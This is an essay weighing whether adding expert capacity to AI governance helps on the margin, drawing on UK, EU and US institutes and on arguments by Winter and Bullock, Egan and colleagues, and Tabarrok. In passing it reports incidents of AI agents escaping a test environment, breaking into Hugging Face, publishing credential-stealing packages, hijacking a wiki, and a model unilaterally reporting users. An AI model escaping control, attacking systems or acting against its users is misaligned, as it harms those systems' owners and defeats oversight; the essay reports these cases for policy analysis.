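# Does more and better-informed AI governance do good on the margin?

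## What the question asks

AI governance is the collection of laws, agencies, standards and informal pressures through which governments, and the bodies they recognise, steer how companies build AI and how people use it. Most people who fund it or work in it assume that a government which understands AI better will also handle it better. That assumption matters when someone has to decide whether to pay for one more expert, such as an adviser in a legislature who has trained large models, or an engineer at a public testing agency who attacks new models before their release. It is easier to find out what such a hire costs than whether it leaves the world better off. At Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of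 a New York Times report. The American counterpart has $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so one hire at the top British rate would take about 2 per cent of its budget.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* makes the usual case for funding AI governance. It recommends that donors support a fellowship that places experts in Congress and federal agencies. The charity points out that fewer than 1 per cent of AI PhD graduates enter government and that officials regulate AI anyway, so scientific literacy should protect the country against too much regulation as well as too little. The claim is attractive because people who disagree about regulation can still agree about hiring. But it is an empirical claim and could be wrong. An adviser may find a real danger, and a minister may then use the finding against a company they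 dislike. An engineer's test results may reassure the public while nothing obliges the company to fix anything. Judging between these possibilities first requires distinguishing several things that the phrase "more AI governance" can mean.

### Capacity and authority

Scholars define governance differently. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert opinion on the future of European AI rules, counts private companies' practices as governance and reserves the term "AI policy" for what public authorities make. A narrower definition of governance, centred on governments, fits this question better because opponents of government action often propose companies' own safety policies as the alternative.

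Capacity is a government's ability to understand AI and act competently on it. It consists of skilled staff, information, testing facilities and working procedures. Authority is the legal power to compel or forbid. A state can have a lot of one and very little of the other, and Europe has an example of each imbalance in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and tells the British government and its allies what it finds. It lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its red team, which simulates attacks, recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of what it might do to computer networks, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. But it has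 no regulatory power, as The Star notes, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. If the red team finds a weakness, it informs the company, which decides what to do.

The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and it gained legal powers to do so on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. Companies face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible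 for using these powers had 36 people a few days before they took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030.

The AI Office does have some expertise. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher count of safety staff, and the office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The gap is wider in the member states, which must enforce much of the rest of the Act. 高 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months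 after the deadline, only eight of them had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for supervision. The AI Office can demand training documents that the British institute never sees, but it still has fewer people than the institute who could make sense of them.

The American body is short of both. The Commerce Department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025), and has since renamed it CAISSI. The center is part of NIST, the department's standards institute. It makes voluntary testing agreements with AI developers, evaluates their models for national-security risks and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It cannot compel a company to do anything, its budget is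 about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had a turbulent 2026.

### More rules or more knowledge

"More governance" usually means more rules, powers or agencies. "Better-informed governance" means that the people who apply the rules, or decide against having any, know more about the technology. Legislators can easily provide the first without the second. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a growing number of AI policy proposals that remain difficult to evaluate. Parliaments could enact all of them and officials would understand the models no better. Conversely, each study that UK AISI publishes adds to what governments know without creating any rules.

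Some rules exist to produce knowledge, so they both add governance and make it better informed. Reporting requirements make companies give information to an agency, often in confidence, and transparency requirements make them publish it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, discusses an abandoned American reporting rule. By its estimate, the rule's whole burden would have been one email every few months from each of about five companies to the Commerce Department. Such a rule adds governance, but nearly all of what it adds is information. A funder who supports "capacity" and opposes "regulation" has to decide which of the two it is.

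Better-informed governance may also lead to more or fewer rules later, even though the definitions treat "more" and "better-informed" separately. Winter and Bullock expect a well-informed government to act less heavy-handedly in an emergency, because it will know which measures it can do without. Someone more suspicious of the state would expect the reverse, because officials who learn what happens inside an industry acquire reasons, and eventually the means, to direct it.

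### On the margin

An effect on the margin is the effect of adding a little more of something to what already exists. A little more AI governance could do harm even if AI governance as a whole does good, or the reverse.

Winter and Bullock, who are not opposed to regulation, grant that excessive rules for nuclear energy arguably did great damage. Hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear plants could have prevented. Suppose this is right, and that the rules as a whole score minus 100 on some scale of public welfare. (The numbers are invented; only their signs matter.) Now the agency hires one more inspector, who understands reactors well. The inspector approves a sound design in one year where a less able colleague would have taken three, and spots the one dangerous cracked pipe among fifty harmless irregularities. The total rises to minus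 98, so the hire did good even though the rules as a whole still do harm. The reverse can also happen. A system of food inspection may save many lives in total while one more form for bakers only wastes their time.

Because the question is about the margin, the history of regulation, good or bad, does not settle it by itself. A person can believe that governments have mostly handled new technologies badly and still want to fund experts in government. The lesson also depends on which part of the history one picks. People who deplore the rules for nuclear reactors would hardly want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons without restriction, a point Winter and Bullock make against the free-market view.

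A weakness of marginal reasoning is that it assumes a small step won't lead to larger ones. If hiring one more inspector makes an agency more likely to get a bigger budget, then a wider mandate, then the power to forbid, the estimate should include those later steps, weighted by how likely they are. How likely they are for AI is one of the main points in dispute. The starting point also differs by country. The hundred-and-first tester in London joins a working laboratory, while a new hire in Washington joins a center without a permanent director, where one good person might do far more or might achieve nothing.

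### What counts as net-positive

An extra unit of governance is net-positive if all its good effects together outweigh all its bad ones. For AI, these include at least the harm it prevents, the benefits it delays or prevents (such as medicines or cheaper services), and its effects on the liberty of people who build and use AI and on the balance of power, both among governments and between governments and everyone else. The "sign" of the effect is whether the total is positive or negative.

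People who agree on the facts can disagree about whether more AI governance does good or harm, because they weigh its effects differently. UK AISI, for example, recruits partly from the intelligence agencies, its interim director came from the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Someone who cares above all about safety will find this reassuring, since publishing a way to break a model's safeguards helps attackers. Someone who worries more about the power of the state will object that it gives security services early knowledge of new hacking abilities that the public cannot examine.

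Other disagreements are about predictions, even though they look like clashes of values. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI research in liberal democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would continue theirs. A supporter of strict limits may fear catastrophe just as much but expect other countries to follow. Evidence could in principle help resolve this kind of dispute, but it will not do much to resolve disputes about values.

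### Why timing makes it harder

If governments could wait to act until they understood AI, one more expert today would add only modest value. Two old ideas from the study of technology explain why waiting has drawbacks.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than laws and institutions can adapt. Exponential growth makes it worse because people are bad at judging such growth. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which covers robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, describes institutions as slow to observe, interpret and respond. An example of slow observation came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test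 environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steers the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post. More testers and better reporting channels should shorten the delays in observing and interpreting, but they can do much less about the delay in responding, which depends on how fast legislatures and courts act.

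Some lawyers doubt that the lag is much of a problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed and time-tested legal system rarely needs to respond to new technology, and that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experiments. If so, an expert who helps a legislature keep up may be helping it regulate when it should not.

The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course but don't know enough about its harms to choose a better one. Later they know the harms, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee air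 pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car. The dilemma is distinct from the pacing problem. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still wouldn't have known which harms to prevent.

Collingridge proposed preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling observe that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his argument. His remedy matters here because somebody has to discover the mistakes, and capacity can help with that even without foresight.

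Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a flaw in Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable. Correctability costs money, and working out how much of it to buy takes some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution or had the means to monitor it. A testing agency faces the same problem, since it can look only for dangers that someone has already thought of. Croy concluded that most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that it is worth finding out how much can be predicted. That seems a fair description of AI. Evaluators can measure how fast a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours, but they have no comparable way to measure how the same model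 will affect the balance of power between states.

### Four positions

Views on the marginal question fall roughly into four camps. Winter and Bullock represent those who would build capacity now. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term and to spend almost without limit on the staff, information and flexible powers that would let them act well if they ever had to. Sceptics of the state reply that officials will eventually use this knowledge and staff for coercion, so government involvement raises the danger. Advocates of waiting, such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, would rely on existing law, voluntary standards and private oversight, and have governments do little more. Advocates of binding limits think knowledge changes too little unless someone can say no to a company, and they want licences or outright bans while the most capable systems can still be controlled.

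## The case for building government capacity now

Winter and Bullock make the fullest case for building capacity in *Radical Optionality* (April 2026). Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that Winter directs. They use "optionality" to mean having many workable responses available once it becomes clear what AI can do.

### Four assumptions

The argument starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how society can best get their benefits and limit their dangers. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. Institutions that can oversee it competently take years to build.

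Winter and Bullock want to hold off on heavy rules for now because AI's future is uncertain. Legislators who regulate a technology in advance have to guess where it is going, and Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at this. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also assume, as a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies usually benefit society in the long run, so they don't want regulators to treat AI as harmful until someone proves otherwise.

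The assumption that oversight is inevitable matters most, because it determines what to compare a capable government with. Someone who distrusts the state would prefer a government that leaves AI alone, but has reason to want competent officials if the alternative is a government that panics and intervenes without understanding the technology. Winter and Bullock think panic is the more realistic alternative. They discuss a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will suddenly see the need to act, forbid private companies to work on transformative AI, and spend trillions of dollars on a state project instead. They are less certain of this than Aschenbrenner, but they reason that such a project would go better if the government had prepared for it, and that a government with other good options would be less likely to start one.

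A sceptic can answer that ignorance also restrains governments, because officials who do not understand a technology may see no reason to control it, or may try and fail. Winter and Bullock say little about this possibility, though much of their case depends on it being rare.

They also give no worked example of how long institutions take to build, though the EU's AI Office has since provided one. Its powers took effect while it was still short of staff. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives examples of both slow and fast government action. American agencies typically take two to three years to make a rule, but in March 2020 the CARES Act, a pandemic relief package, went from first negotiations to the president's signature in little more than a week. Congress can provide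 money and legal powers quickly in an emergency, but not experienced testers. Long lead times are therefore a good reason to start early on staff, laboratories and procedures, but a weaker reason to start early on new legal powers, which Winter and Bullock also want ready in advance.

### The 5 per cent argument

The proposal is "radical" because its budget is almost unlimited, and Winter and Bullock include effort and political capital in that budget as well as money. They argue that even if there were a 95 per cent chance that the money for some measure would be wasted, the 5 per cent chance of improving how society handles the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

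Suppose a programme costs $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends on its AI Security Institute in a year, and has a 5 per cent chance of success. For the expected benefit to be $100 billion, a thousand times the cost, success has to be worth $2 trillion, or about 2 per cent of what the world economy produces in a year. If AI is comparable to the industrial revolution, a programme that makes the transition go slightly better could plausibly be worth that much.

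But Winter and Bullock's calculation assumes that the programme cannot do harm. If it can, its expected value is *pB* − *qH* − *C*, where *p* is the chance that it helps, *B* is the benefit if it does, *q* is the chance that it does harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the programme's cost. Suppose that *H* is also $2 trillion, because a government that handles the transition badly can do as much damage as a good one prevents. If the chance of harm is 5 per cent, the expected harm cancels the expected benefit, and the programme loses what it cost. At 6 per cent, it loses $20 billion in expectation, two hundred times its cost. As the stakes rise, the cost matters less and whether the programme is likelier to help than to harm matters more.

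Winter and Bullock partly allow for this. They warn against counterproductive interventions and apply the argument only to measures that seem likely to do net good. With that condition the reasoning is sound, but it then assumes that a measure is beneficial and shows only that it is worth paying for. They notice the same weakness in an argument they reject, that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit from AI. They answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes are huge on both sides. The stakes of building government capacity are also huge on both sides.

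Besides money, a testing agency requires political support and engineers, and governments can't simply create more of either. A senator who uses up favours on the agency has fewer left for anything else, and an engineer who joins it is no longer working on safety at a company or a university.

### What the information duties produce

Whether capacity is more likely to help than harm therefore depends on what a government builds. Winter and Bullock believe their measures would place negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. They put information first because they think agencies make better decisions when they know more. They present this as a generally accepted fact, supported by legal scholarship and common sense, and do not argue for it at length.

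Transparency requirements are meant to let outsiders help with oversight. If a company has to publish its safety plans, academics and rival engineers can find flaws in them at no cost to the government. Legislators who later want stricter rules will also know what companies already do. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the leading American example. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that includes the results of their risk assessments. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

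These laws add less new information than they seem to. Developers such as Anthropic were already voluntarily publishing much of what the laws require, as Lawfare, a legal affairs site, points out. The laws mainly affect companies that were not, and they prevent the others from stopping. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and another trade group opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

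Reporting requirements can go into more detail, because the information goes to an agency in confidence. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs describes its safety and security measures in one document and explains in another how a particular model complies with them. The AI Office receives some of this material. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would leave such reporting to the federal government, since states mostly lack the means to store and use sensitive information.

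The US government nearly had a rule of this kind. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems report the results of their internal safety tests and how they protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock think the rule would have required only an occasional email from about five companies. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. The department dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In an October 2024 post, LawAI had called the same proposal "the most significant federal AI regulation to date". Both descriptions can be right, since there was hardly any other federal AI regulation at the time.

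Its legal basis was more controversial than its content. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry when national defence requires it. Egan and colleagues report that critics thought this stretched a defence power into the peacetime regulation of private companies. Someone who doesn't object to five companies sending emails can still worry about a president using a defence power to collect them. An ordinary statute with the same content would avoid that problem.

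The laws that did pass faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. In a LawAI commentary, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that this duty arguably did not apply. For most kinds of incident, the law requires a report only after actual harm, and the harm required ranges from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard to establish without the investigation that a report might start. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. In August,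 Jonathan Snow, a California emergency-services official, told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Even a report that met the threshold would have contained little. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. According to CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and companies may remove what they consider trade secrets before legislators see them.

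The European rules worked better, though partly because OpenAI cooperated. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. But the Act's definition of a serious incident requires something like a death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines, which bind neither companies nor courts, also count serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Outside researchers, not the company or the AI Office, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked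 German wiki*.

This record does not refute the case for information duties, because we can learn little about a better duty from one that nobody had to follow. LawAI has proposed repairs. It wants California to require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if nobody is harmed. It would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's models. SB 53 covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model chiefly responsible for the breach exceeded that figure. But LawAI also wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony after an incident, and this power to investigate goes well beyond requiring an email every few months. There is a good reason for it, since Arnold and Llerena observe that information is only as valuable as the actions it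 informs, but the same reasoning tends to turn an information duty into something stronger.

### Whistleblowers, tests, security and staff

Whistleblower protection helps the government learn what companies would rather not report. Most employees of frontier developers can already report a breach of the law under California's general protections. Winter and Bullock want to extend protection to reports of dangers that break no law. They think Anthropic could probably have legally released Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities, without warning. SB 53 protects people who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks, so an ordinary engineer who noticed one would have less protection. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public. In 2024, as Egan and colleagues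 recount, anonymous OpenAI employees complained that company paperwork required them to tell the company about any contact with regulators, and OpenAI released former employees from such agreements only after a public backlash. Overly broad protection could make it easier for employees to take trade secrets, but that seems a modest drawback.

Model evaluations give officials results and practice, and also early warning. Egan and colleagues argue that cheaper, foreign and freely downloadable models will soon be able to do whatever the best models can do today. If a pre-release test shows that a model can help attack a power station, the government has some months to improve power stations' defences, without having to restrict the model. This is the best example in either work of knowledge improving a decision without coercion.

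In the United States the testing depends on the companies' consent, which they could withdraw. Egan and colleagues mention a developer that reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of the risk of liability and regulation. Candour can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic was criticised for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the authorities, and several competitors' models did the same in later tests. If disclosing problems makes a company look more dangerous than its competitors, voluntary disclosure is likely to decline.

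Security standards are meant to keep decisions about a model with the people who are supposed to make them. If a foreign state steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, neither the developer nor its government can delay or restrict the model's use. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary standards that the government would then make a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department does with its existing cybersecurity certification. The standards would be effectively mandatory for a company that depends on such contracts, though it should want to protect the weights anyway.

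Winter and Bullock think hiring matters most. They want governments to employ more first-rate people than their current duties require, as a reserve for emergencies. They suggest creating a corps of private-sector experts whom Washington could call up in a crisis, and reducing the political pressure in Brussels to spread jobs evenly among the member states' nationalities. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid post in the 2025 budget for AI evaluation at NIST, the parent institute of the American testing center, carried a salary of $164,000, while OpenAI offered between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares, for a similar role. Even the top British rate is just below OpenAI's range. Egan and colleagues recommend $59.2 million a year for the American center, roughly six times its present budget.

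The programme's remaining item concerns authority more than capacity. Winter and Bullock want flexible rules, such as conditional ones that take effect only when a specified event occurs. They would also let agencies decide, and keep revising, which models a law covers, because a definition fixed in a statute quickly goes out of date. The reasoning is good, but an agency that can change which models a law covers has considerable power over companies with borderline models. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this and would limit the authority that legislatures delegate.

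### Late adoption and emergency planning

The argument that delay leads to panic has a counterpart in the debate on how governments should use AI. Vaintrob (2025) warned in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research group Forethought, that the US government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department alone accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen because old computer systems, complicated procurement and a shortage of technical staff would continue to slow the government down while AI improved.

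Vaintrob warns that moving slowly now raises the risk of a rush later. After a conspicuous failure or a change of priorities, agencies might hurry to automate and cut corners. By then the systems would be more powerful and so more dangerous to use without testing, fewer companies might be selling them, and officials could have too little experience to bargain well or spot a bad product. An agency that had started earlier could have made its mistakes with weaker tools. Vaintrob also sees dangers in starting early. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might misuse them, rival states might speed up their own adoption, and officials who get used to automation might want more of it than they can safely handle. A late rush is also not certain, since the government might never catch up and become largely ineffective. The essay recommends preparing for both outcomes. Teams of outside experts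 could join an agency at short notice if there is a rush, and independent auditors could stand in for a government that can no longer do the job.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to the legal scholar Nick Caputo's hopeful account of bureaucracies with advanced AI, the economist James Broughel (2026) argues that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use better tools to produce better-looking justifications for what they wanted to do anyway. The objection applies to staff as well as software, since an agency that gains credit for looking busy could use twenty new engineers to look busier. Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives. Winter and Bullock's measures would do little to change those incentives, apart from the scrutiny that published information allows.

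*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* reaches conclusions close to Winter and Bullock's, but it is not independent support, because Founders Pledge, the charity that recommends funding government expertise, paid for it and Bullock commented on a draft. In the report, Egan and colleagues divide readiness into three capacities. Situational awareness means knowing what new models can do and how that affects national security. Policy agility means being able to change the rules quickly when necessary. Incident response means containing an accident or attack and learning from it.

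The division shows where knowledge alone is not enough. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies together held the intelligence needed to anticipate the plot, but nobody had combined it. AI also leaves little time for deliberation. In the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI Action Plan and its publication, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to write "playbooks" in advance that set out which powers they could use in each situation. They also think a well-rehearsed response would protect the industry, since a badly handled disaster could set AI back for decades, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

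Agility and incident response involve more government authority than the word "preparedness" suggests. Egan and colleagues list the National Emergencies Act, which lets a president activate more than 130 separate statutory powers, among the existing tools for fast action. They want the government to prepare a system of mandatory testing, close to licensing, under which no developer could release a model with dangerous military uses before showing that its safeguards were adequate. They also propose a board with subpoena power to investigate AI incidents, because an earlier board for cyber incidents relied on companies' cooperation and could not find out enough. That board completed only three major investigations and ran into reluctance when it looked into Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

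### Replies to the objections

Winter and Bullock anticipate the objection that a government with more tools to intervene will find more reasons to use them. They offer several replies of varying strength. One is that most of their measures are poorly suited to coercion. A testing laboratory or a protected whistleblower, for example, cannot forbid anything. This is a real argument, because a critic can check it against each measure. But the list of measures they give here omits flexible rules and definitions, the part of their programme best suited to coercion.

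Winter and Bullock also say that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. This helps against an overzealous agency, but White House oversight offers no protection if the White House itself wants to misuse the agency. They add that good design should make abuse preventable if people take the problem seriously, but give no reason to expect that people will. In a shorter version of the essay, Bullock (2026) admits being unable to promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. Bullock has a better argument for companies. If a surge of public fear is coming anyway, they may prefer a government that can regulate precisely to one that can only regulate crudely.

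California gives some indication of how this works in practice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (*California SB 53*, in the legislation database AGORA, 2025). Less than a year later, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). By December he was planning a further order to introduce new rules faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026).

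The causes of California's move toward binding rules fit Winter and Bullock's account better than the fear that a duty to inform leads to such rules, even though the duty did come first. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites revelations about apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and about agents that defeated companies' security measures. OpenAI and outside investigators provided the details of the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 had not required anyone to report. The demand for stricter rules would probably have arisen without that transparency law. We don't yet know whether California will write better rules because it had the law.

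Winter and Bullock concede that their aims conflict on democratic legitimacy. An agency that can skip public consultation acts faster, but the public loses its say. They say governments must strike a balance, which doesn't resolve the conflict. Their better argument is that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with a secret crash programme like the one Aschenbrenner predicts, which would be deeply undemocratic. Like the rest of their case, this argument assumes that the state will eventually step in whatever happens. It also supports adding staff and information much better than it supports procedural shortcuts, since a well-informed agency can still consult the public.

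Winter and Bullock take the fear of concentrated power most seriously, and they change their proposal in response to it. Emergency powers were long a popular subject in writing on AI governance, because a rogue system or an engineered plague would require fast executive action. Winter and Bullock deliberately do not ask for more of these powers, since a government could use them against its opponents, and they cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. They are more cautious on this point than Egan and colleagues. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, though that would require a reliable way to test for this and a government willing to accept the restriction.

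Winter and Bullock's most useful distinction is between measures that help a government protect its citizens and measures that help it threaten them just as much. A funder can check which kind a post or programme supports before paying for it. Whistleblower protection clearly belongs to the first group. Model evaluations are harder to judge, because an agency that can measure how well a model breaks into computer networks also learns which model its government's security services would find most useful. Winter and Bullock grant that skilled evaluators might contribute to bad outcomes in some situations, which they consider "quite unlikely", but they do not explain why.

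## The case that government involvement raises the danger

Sceptics of the state think skilled officials are quite likely to contribute to bad outcomes because of the incentives they face. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) made this case in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He grants that AI companies put the world at risk, but argues that to justify more government involvement, someone would also have to show that governments can reliably improve what companies do.

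### What officials gain and lose

Tabarrok argues that a government consists of thousands of people who pursue their own welfare under loose constraints. They have little reason to weigh harms that fall abroad or after the next election, as nearly all the harm from a global catastrophe would. As evidence, Tabarrok cites the enormous public debts that governments leave to future generations and the billions they spend on fossil fuel subsidies while neglecting a carbon tax.

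Officials gain from outdoing rival states. By 2024, autonomous drones were already being used in combat in Ukraine and Israel, and the US military had AI contracts with Palantir and Anduril. Nuclear technology is the precedent, since the governments that strictly regulated civilian reactors also raced each other to build nuclear weapons.

Governments also favour small, well-organised groups. A rule could earn each of 1,000 copyright holders $10,000 a year and cost each of 100 million consumers 20 cents a year. Consumers would lose $20 million in total and the copyright holders would gain $10 million, but only the copyright holders would have a reason to lobby. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the Senate in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten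 humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

Tabarrok concludes that regulation would slow the useful applications of AI while leaving armies and police free to carry on, causing "a relative speed up of the most dystopian uses". But a relative speed-up doesn't necessarily mean more danger. If rules halve the pace of civilian AI and don't affect military AI, military uses make up a larger share of the total but arrive no sooner. The public loses benefits, but it is in greater danger only if civilian AI would have supplied defences, or if the government moves the engineers and chips no longer needed for civilian AI into weapons.

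David Mathers, in a comment on Tabarrok's essay, objected that regulating AI companies and building military AI are separate choices. A state can leave OpenAI alone and spend heavily on military AI, or do the opposite, so a fear of military AI is no reason to oppose rules for companies. Mathers added that companies do much of the basic research, so rules that slow them should slow armies too. This seems to me the most damaging reply to the essay's main conclusion. But it assumes that the two choices are independent, which is less certain when the people who test a company's model and the people who want to buy it work for the same president, as they do in the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

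On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would entrust a catastrophic risk to companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies plan for the future better than politicians because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. For example, a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But the damage in this example falls on the farm itself. If an AI company causes a disaster that costs the world trillions, its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so the share price reflects only a small part of the harm. The essay acknowledges that companies do a lot of harm to others, so the farmer example does little to support its argument.

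Governments' record is also more mixed than debt and climate change suggest. They banned CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although much of the harm lay abroad and in the future. They have also sometimes hired people who care about catastrophic risk. Mathers pointed to the Biden administration's choice of Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, for a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British institute, wrote that it took both misuse and loss of control seriously. These appointments show that governments sometimes attend to such risks, but not that the attention lasts. Sourbut called the situation "contingent and precious", and both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names.

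Other critics accepted the essay's premises but disputed its conclusion. A commenter, tlevin, said the essay shows only that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that a specific reform would do harm. Another, Mjreard, argued that people who pushed Germany to invest in solar research in the early 2000s did not have to support its restrictions on nuclear power. At the margin, their choice was between a bad energy policy with solar research and one without it. Tabarrok called this fair but maintained that even specific advocacy can backfire, citing an American environmental law.

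### The environmental precedent

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. *How Long Does It Take?*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, describes the levels of review. A project likely to have significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, a comprehensive study that also considers alternatives. If the effects are uncertain, the agency can start with a shorter environmental assessment. For kinds of action that rarely have significant effects, it can use a "categorical exclusion" and skip both. Tabarrok regards NEPA and related laws as roughly the most that AI safety campaigners could hope for. Environmentalists got the legal powers they asked for, but those powers restrained the government more than anyone else.

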